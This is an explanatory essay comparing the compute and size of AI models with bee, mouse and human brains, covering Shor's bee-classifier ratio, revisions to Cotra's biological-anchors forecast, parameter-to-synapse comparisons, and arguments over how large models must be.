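5 × 10⁸ × (12/18) × (32/112)² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁷ FLOP

Shor's calculation uses 122 instead of 112, which is how she reached 2 × 10⁷. Correcting this lowers the central ratio only to about 800. A larger problem is that the shortcut ignores layer width and how early each network shrinks the image. A layer that keeps twice the resolution in each direction needs four times the compute, so the model's actual compute could be well above this estimate. Shor acknowledges that a count from the network's published design would probably be more accurate.

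She also counts the model's compute for only one image. A bee has to look at the sample and the four options on every visit, while the model has already processed its five examples when the count begins. Counting the compute for all six images reduces the central estimate of the gap from a factor of 1,000 to about 170.

### From 2050 to 2035

Shor then used the ratio to adjust the forecast. If classifiers need a thousandth of a bee's compute, a transformative model might need a thousandth of a human's. Dividing Carlsmith's range for the human brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, by a thousand gives 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴, with a midpoint of 10¹². Cotra had used 10¹⁶, four orders of magnitude more.

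Such a change affects training compute even more, because in Cotra's model a smaller network also needs less data. The number of training examples grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so training compute grows as the power 1.8. A network 10⁴ times smaller would then take about 10⁷ times less compute to train. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra expected effective compute, which combines the compute developers can afford with the efficiency of their algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, growing by a factor of 10⁷ takes about 13 years. When Shor ran Cotra's full model, the median date moved by a similar amount, from around 2050 to around 2035.

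She advised readers to move only to about 2045, because she was very unsure of the ratio and thought the comparison was biased against the bees. She also took the result as modest support for biological anchors, because a thousandfold gap is no larger than the uncertainties in the estimates. This test is lenient, because the possible answers run from 17 to 90,000 and only an enormous mismatch would fail it. Still, the result does count against errors of the size Cotra had set out to exclude.

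### Was the bee at a disadvantage?

Rohin Shah, the editor of the Alignment Newsletter, argued in a comment on Shor's post that we should expect a network trained for a single task to beat an animal that does many. Bees also use their eyes to detect movement and judge depth. They can probably classify a wider variety of images than the network. They may recognise the right picture but fly somewhere else, in which case a 60% score understates what they know.

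Another commenter recalled that bees were rather bad with abstract shapes. Shor replied that bees are good with them, and that in one experiment they sorted symbols by symmetry with about 85% accuracy. The reply strengthens Shah's point.

Shah guessed that these biases accounted for a factor of 50. A transformative model would then need 20 times less compute than a human brain, a figure he called a wild guess, and he too arrived at a date of about 2045. He expected specialisation to be less of an advantage for transformative AI, which would need a fairly broad understanding of the world.

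Shor agreed that the bee's other abilities were probably the largest source of bias, but she did not know how to correct for them. As a partial check, she considered Carlsmith's guess that people use between 0.3% and 10% of the visual cortex to classify images. Applying those fractions to the mushroom bodies would shrink the thousandfold gap to a factor of between 3 and 100. Shor thought that even on the lowest estimates, bees were about ten times less efficient after allowing for their lower accuracy.

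Compute is also only one measure of efficiency. Bees learned the matching rule from four pictures and applied it to categories without further training, whereas few-shot models train on orders of magnitude more examples of such tasks. Shor allows that evolution may have supplied some of the knowledge the bees did not get from training. But the bees were no more accurate with flowers than with the other pictures, which suggests that familiarity did not help them much.

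Her figures leave out training. One commenter objected that most of a model's compute goes into training, so counting only classification makes the model look more efficient than it is. But a fair total for the bee would also have to include evolution, and nobody has a good figure for that. Shor suggested comparing what a bee learns in its lifetime with what a language model such as GPT-3 learns from examples in its prompt.

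Some corrections would widen the gap. For example, engineers can greatly reduce the compute a trained classifier needs, with a small loss of accuracy, by storing its weights at lower precision and skipping those close to zero. But most of the known problems with the comparison favour the model, so Shah's figure of 20 seems a better guide than Shor's figure of 1,000.

### A simulated bee

Another commenter said that if a bee needed only this one skill to survive, it would probably have evolved to do it with far fewer neurons. *A neuromorphic model of active vision* (MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the University of Sheffield, suggests how few might be enough. It simulates a bee that scans a pattern as it flies past.

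The simulated eye has 5,625 light receptors. Their signals pass through 625 neurons, then 250, and then 50 in the lobula, the last visual stage before the mushroom bodies. Each lobula neuron combines signals from five successive moments of the flight, delayed so that they arrive together. The researchers first exposed this network to images of flowers and natural scenes without reward, and the lobula neurons became sensitive to edges at particular angles. A simulated mushroom body then learned from reward and punishment which of two patterns to choose.

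The simulated bee could tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign at least 96% of the time when it scanned only the lower half, as real bees do. When it stayed still, its accuracy fell to 60%, where chance is 50%. Movement therefore improved accuracy in a way that might otherwise require a larger network. The model could still distinguish human faces with only 36 lobula neurons, but not with 16. Lars Chittka, one of the researchers, called the numbers "staggeringly small" in the University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI*.

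The figure of 36 covers only the narrowest part of the network. About 6,500 receptors and neurons come before the learning stage, which is still less than 1% of a bee's neuron count. The tasks were also easier than Zhang's in one respect, because the simulated bee chose between two patterns at a time. It failed on patterns with differently angled lines in each quarter, which real bees can tell apart.

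MaBouDi and colleagues' model suggests that Shor's estimate of a third is high, although they did not measure how much of its brain a real bee uses in a maze. If the task used 1% of the brain's compute, the central gap would be about 30. Shor's choice of region was also doubtful, because much of the visual processing happens in the optic lobes, before signals reach the mushroom bodies.

### How the forecast aged

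In a 2026 review, Alexander wrote that Cotra's date of around 2050 for transformative AI no longer seemed plausible, and attributed most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Her estimate relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the training compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she expected slower progress on transformative AI. John Crox later put newer measurements into Tom Davidson's updated version of her model and got a median date of 2030.

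By this account, the main mistake was in the assumed rate of progress, not in the conversion from brains to models. Shor's forecast of 2035 came closer than Cotra's 2050, but Shor had reduced the size of the required model and kept the same rate of progress, so the faster progress since then doesn't confirm Shor's ratio.

David Schneider-Joseph raised a separate problem with the conversion in a comment on the review. Cotra estimated that human technology was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. Her reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a computer chip. Schneider-Joseph observed that most of these reference points had little to do with the machine-learning algorithms of 2020, and would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later. Alexander, who quoted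 the comment in *Open Thread 422* (2026), had not heard the point before and wondered whether everyone had missed it.

Comparisons with bees are less open to this criticism, because the result depends on the network. If a newer classifier reached the same 72.8% with a tenth of the compute, Shor's method would give a ratio of 10,000, even though the bee had not changed.

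## Language models against mice and larger mammals

A language model cannot fly through a maze, so anyone who wants to rank it among the animals usually falls back on size. The simplest method counts each parameter as one synapse and looks for an animal whose brain has the same number. In 2023 a half-serious online post turned this into a unit of measurement. It defined a billion parameters as one "bee", since a honeybee has about a billion synapses, and matched well-known language models with animals:

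| Model | Parameters, in billions | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Ada (OpenAI) | 0.35 | Cricket |
| Babbage (OpenAI) | 1.3 | Cockroach |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 | Hedgehog or quail |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 | Ferret or partridge |
| PaLM (Google) | 540 | Chinchilla |

Another OpenAI model, with nearly 7 billion parameters, fell into a gap between the insects and the mammals. Nobody had counted a chinchilla's synapses, so the post guessed that it has about 500 billion, the figure for a rabbit of similar size.

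### Two ways to reach a billion

The post got its billion from the mushroom bodies alone, which it treated as the bee's forebrain. They contain about 170,000 neurons. The post reduced this to 140,000, because the counting method tends to overcount, and gave each neuron 7,000 synapses, a figure from the human brain:

140,000 × 7,000 ≈ 1 billion

The usual estimate of a billion synapses, which the computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2017) also gives, covers the whole bee brain and assumes roughly 1,000 synapses per neuron. It agrees only by coincidence with the estimate that counts just the mushroom bodies, at 7,000 synapses per neuron. At 7,000 per neuron, the whole brain would have nearly 7 billion synapses, and at 1,000 the mushroom bodies would have 0.14 billion.

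The post used the same multiplier, 7,000 synapses per neuron, for most of its mammals. GPT-3 matches a hedgehog because its 175 billion parameters divided by 7,000 is 25 million, about the number of neurons in a hedgehog's forebrain. But the number of synapses per neuron varies between species. Researchers at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory compared the visual cortex of mice and macaques and found two to five times more synapses per neuron in the mice. If that holds across the brain, a fixed multiplier ranks monkeys too far above mice. Gregg Wildenberg, one of the researchers, said the result complicates an unspoken assumption that "having more neuronal connections means that you're smarter".

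### GPT-3 and the mouse

Anatomists know the mouse brain much better than the hedgehog's. *Revealing the Synaptic Hodology of Mammalian Neural Circuits With Multiscale Neurocartography* puts the whole mouse brain at 75 million neurons and a trillion synapses. In *A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome*, Reimann, Gevaert and colleagues (2019) built a statistical model of the neocortex alone, with about 10 million neurons and 88 billion synapses.

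| | Synapses | GPT-3's parameters ÷ synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | 88 billion | 2.0 |
| Whole mouse brain | 1 trillion | 0.18 |

GPT-3 is therefore twice the size of a mouse's cortex and less than a fifth the size of its brain.

Neither the cortical figure nor the whole-brain figure of a trillion synapses is a direct count, and the two are hard to reconcile. Reimann and colleagues scaled their model to an earlier measurement of 0.72 synapses per cubic micrometre, which implies a cortex of about 122 cubic millimetres in a brain of about 500. For the whole brain to contain a trillion synapses, the rest of it would need about 2.4 per cubic micrometre, more than three times the density of the cortex. But *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide* (Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite pattern, with high densities in the cortex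 and low ones in the cerebellum and brainstem. Either the cortical figure is too low, the whole-brain figure is too high, or both.

Santuy and colleagues labelled two proteins found at excitatory synapses, which make the next cell more likely to fire. They counted the glowing spots across the brain and converted the count to synapses using a ratio measured by electron microscope in the hippocampus. Because some synapses lack both proteins, the results are minimums. In the area of the cortex that handles touch, they found 1.4 to 1.9 synapses per cubic micrometre. If the whole cortex were that dense, it would have 170 to 230 billion synapses, about as many as GPT-3 has parameters.

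The comparison with the whole mouse brain is safer. GPT-3 would have as many parameters as the brain has synapses only if the brain averaged 0.35 synapses per cubic micrometre, and even the sparse cerebellar cortex has at least 0.5.

### Which part of the brain should count?

A mouse uses its brain to smell, run, keep warm, find its way home and do much else, so comparing the whole brain with a language model may be unfair to the model. A 2022 blog analysis tried to correct for this by dividing the human brain into parts and matching each part with a model that does a similar job.

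It started from 16 billion neurons in the cortex and assumed 1,000 synapses for each, at the low end of the usual range, which gives 16 trillion synapses. Anatomists divide the cortex into roughly 50 areas, and the two classic language regions, Broca's and Wernicke's areas, cover 3 of them, or about 6%. The shares for hearing and vision are similarly rough estimates.

| Part of the human cortex | Share | Synapses | Parameters in a 2022 model for a related task |
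|---|---|---|---|
| Language areas | 6% | 1 trillion | 540 billion (PaLM) |
| Hearing | 7% | 1.1 trillion | 1 to 2 billion (Whisper, speech to text) |
| Vision | 30% | 4.8 trillion | About 0.1 billion (image classifiers) |

The analysis put the language areas at 400 to 700 billion synapses, although 6% of 16 trillion is closer to 1 trillion. By either figure, PaLM is about as large as the part of the brain it most resembles. The analysis concluded that language models were already near human level at language, to within a factor of ten.

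The match between PaLM and the language areas depends on assuming 1,000 connections per neuron. AI Impacts used 7,000 for the same tissue, which would make the language areas about 13 times the size of PaLM. The other two rows fit poorly even with the lower figure. Whisper, an OpenAI program, transcribed speech nearly as well as people do with about a thousandth as many connections as the auditory cortex. Either such models need far fewer connections than the brain does, or the auditory cortex does much besides transcribing speech. The second explanation must be at least partly right, because the auditory cortex also locates sounds and recognises voices.

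Counting synapses by region also gives the cerebellum less weight than counting neurons does. Most of its neurons are tiny granule cells with about five synapses each, so 70 billion of them contribute only 350 billion synapses. Another 15 million large cells, with 10,000 to 100,000 synapses each, bring the total for the human cerebellum to between 0.5 and 1.9 trillion, at most about 12% of the cortex's 16 trillion. It is therefore less puzzling that elephants have more neurons than humans, since nearly all the extra neurons are in the cerebellum.

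### The models of 2026

Few developers of leading models publish their models' sizes, but releasing a model's parameters reveals its size. The French company Mistral announced Large 4 in October 2026. According to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’*, it has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported the release of the parameters later that month.

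"Active" refers to a design that many large models share. The network contains many alternative blocks, and for each token (a word or part of a word) it selects a few of them and leaves the rest idle. Mistral Large 4 therefore uses about 5% of itself at a time, and which animal it matches depends on the number one chooses:

| Mistral Large 4 | Parameters | In "bees" | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|---|
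| Total | 1 trillion | 1,000 | A whole mouse brain, or twice a rabbit by the 2023 post's figure |
| Active | 49 billion | 49 | About half a mouse's cortex |

One mouse and two rabbits share a cell because the published figures are 1 trillion synapses for a mouse and 500 billion for a rabbit. The mouse figure covers the entire brain, but the rabbit figure has no stated derivation and may cover less, which could explain the odd result.

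Total parameters are the better counterpart of synapses. An idle block keeps its trained values, just as a synapse keeps its strength when no spike arrives, and most of a brain's synapses are also inactive at any moment. Active parameters are better for comparing computation. Each one takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so Mistral Large 4 needs about 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At 40 tokens a second, it would use about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, roughly the same as the earlier estimate for a mouse.

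When developers disclose nothing about a model, outsiders have to infer its size. Our World in Data publishes a chart of parameter counts with 90% confidence ranges that run from a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models to a factor of 31 for the most speculative. With the widest range, an estimate of one trillion parameters spans 32 billion, equivalent to a third of a mouse's cortex, to 31 trillion, equivalent to 31 mouse brains, which is too wide to match the model to a particular mammal.

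These errors are too small to close the gap between models and people. In his essay *Hostages*, the mathematician Ernesto Mordecki (2026) puts the largest networks at 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters and the human brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. On these figures, the brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many synapses as the largest networks have parameters.

AI Impacts does not appear to have made a ranking of this kind. Its *Animal intelligence* category page lists only the study of birds and primates.

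### A proof from a small brain

If one parameter were equivalent to one synapse, a model with a trillion parameters should have roughly the abilities of a mouse. But in November 2026 a model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof while working with Claude, the company's model. He released it as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

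Anthropic does not publish Claude's size. If it has close to a trillion parameters, that is at most a hundredth of the number of synapses in a human brain, and even 31 trillion would be fewer. A mouse brain has about as many synapses as Mistral's model has parameters, but a mouse cannot do arithmetic beyond small quantities. Equating one parameter with one synapse has predicted very poorly which tasks a network can do.

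Some critics of brain comparisons expected the opposite error. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), Srikanth Ramaswamy, a neuroscientist at Newcastle University, said that artificial networks have "no way to reason" like a human brain and that more biological detail would help. A network without that detail produced the proof a year and a half later. The historian of science Matthew Cobb told the magazine that even a maggot has knowledge of its surroundings that computers lack. His objection is harder to settle because it concerns what counts as knowing. But it does point to something the proof doesn't show, since a maggot learns by acting in its surroundings and proving theorems doesn't require a body.

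### Do parameters hold more than synapses?

Storage capacity does not support one explanation for the failure, that a parameter is worth many synapses. Estimates from synapse anatomy suggest that a synapse's strength carries about 5 bits of information. Engineers can reduce a network's parameters to 8 bits each, and sometimes 4, with little loss of performance. At 8 bits, a trillion parameters hold 8 × 10¹² bits, while 10¹⁴ synapses hold 5 × 10¹⁴. That is about 60 times as many bits, which is not much smaller than the 100-fold gap in the number of connections.

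A parameter may still do more than a synapse, because a computer can use it in many places. An image classifier typically stores one detector for a given edge and applies it at every position in an image. A brain cannot move a synapse, so the visual cortex needs a separate copy of the circuit for each part of the visual field. Language models similarly apply the same parameters to every token in a long text. This reuse could explain much of the thousandfold gap in vision and hearing. It is less clear how much it explains in mathematics, where a person also uses the same brain for each step of an argument.

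One advantage of synapses is that many can undergo both fast, temporary changes and slow, lasting ones, which lets a brain adapt while it is working.

### Small networks, long training

Another reply is that ability depends mostly on the total computation spent on learning, so size was the wrong thing to count. That total is roughly the size of the network multiplied by how long it trains. On this view, a small network that trains for a long time can match a large one that trains briefly.

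Language models train for a long time. Mordecki estimates that they read about 10¹³ words or tokens, while a person encounters perhaps 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 80 years without sleeping would reach only 10¹⁰ words.

Mistral's announcement makes it possible to put rough numbers on the reply. Franzen reports that the company trained Large 4 for about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each averaged a tenth of the B200's 8-bit peak, which is an assumption, the total is

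4,000 chips × 5.2 million seconds × 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A human brain running at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s uses about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years. A mouse that lives for two years uses about 2.5 × 10²⁰. The model used 80,000 times as much compute as the mouse, whose synapse count it matches, and about 20 times as much as a 30-year-old person. Carlsmith's range for the brain extends a hundredfold in each direction, so the person could have used more compute than the model, but the mouse would have used less anywhere in that range.

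This matches models' abilities much better than the parameter count does. It also helps explain why biological brains are so large. Animals get little data in their lifetimes and have to learn quickly, so extra synapses may help them learn more from each experience. Large and small mammals probably receive similar amounts of visual information, yet larger ones have evolved more visual cortex, which suggests that a larger visual cortex helps even when the amount of data stays the same.

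More training can make up for a smaller network only up to a point, because a network must be large enough to contain a solution before training can find it. A thousand-parameter model could not learn to write proofs from any amount of text. Like the comparison with bees, the calculation leaves out evolution. It also treats all data as equally useful. Animals choose much of what they experience, such as by turning to look at something unfamiliar, and a second of such experience may be more useful for learning than a second of random text.

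### How much of a brain does a model replace?

A trillion parameters might also be enough because a language model does only part of a brain's work. Much of a mammal's brain handles tasks like moving limbs and regulating the heartbeat, which a language model doesn't do. For language, the 2022 breakdown supports this explanation, since the sizes roughly matched.

The share of the brain that is comparable to a language model grows as models gain abilities. In 2022, language models were poor at abstract logic and long-term consistency, so it was reasonable to leave out the brain regions that handle them. A valid proof of 17 million lines requires a great deal of both abilities. If Claude's work corresponds to that of the language areas plus whatever regions a mathematician uses, then the model should be compared with much more than 6% of the cortex, and it again looks small.

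The three explanations could all be true, and the thousandfold gap between Shor's classifier and a bee is ambiguous in the same way. A single network that saw, moved and reasoned as well as a mammal would help distinguish them. If it needed only a trillion parameters, the idea that models can be small because they do less would be much less convincing.

### The case for far larger models

Some researchers still expect much larger networks because of the brain's synapse count. In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that the human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and that its neurons are more complex than artificial ones. They suggest that human-level intelligence may need 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps even 10¹⁸ or 10²¹, and question whether 10¹² would be enough.

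Wright and colleagues have a practical interest in the question. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 10¹⁸ parameters would fill an exabyte (a million terabytes). Storing it in current flash memory would take about 250 square metres of surface, and reading it once at a terabit per second would take 90 days. They therefore propose building a trained network directly into a material, such as a block of glass whose internal structure bends light as the network requires. They do not claim to know that AI will need models this large, but they argue that developers have generally used whatever capacity became available. This is a good reason to expect larger models, though it is not evidence that intelligence requires them.

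The biological argument has weakened since models began doing research mathematics. It could still hold for a broader human-like intelligence that includes skilled movement and learning from few examples. The lowest of the three figures, 10¹⁵ parameters, is also fairly modest. It amounts to ten parameters per synapse if the human brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, or one per synapse at the highest common estimate of 10¹⁵.

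The larger figures assume that a brain has learned far more separate values than it has synapses. With 10¹⁴ synapses, 10¹⁸ parameters means 10,000 adjustable numbers per synapse, and 10²¹ means ten million. The single-neuron experiments, in which imitating one cell took a network several layers deep, show that a neuron may do a lot of computation, but not that it has learned that many separate values. If all neurons of one type follow the same complicated rules, a model could store those rules once and reuse them, and would need extra parameters only for what differs from cell to cell. Even if every neuron had five adjustable settings, such as its firing threshold, they would add less than 1% to the thousand or more values already stored in its synapses.
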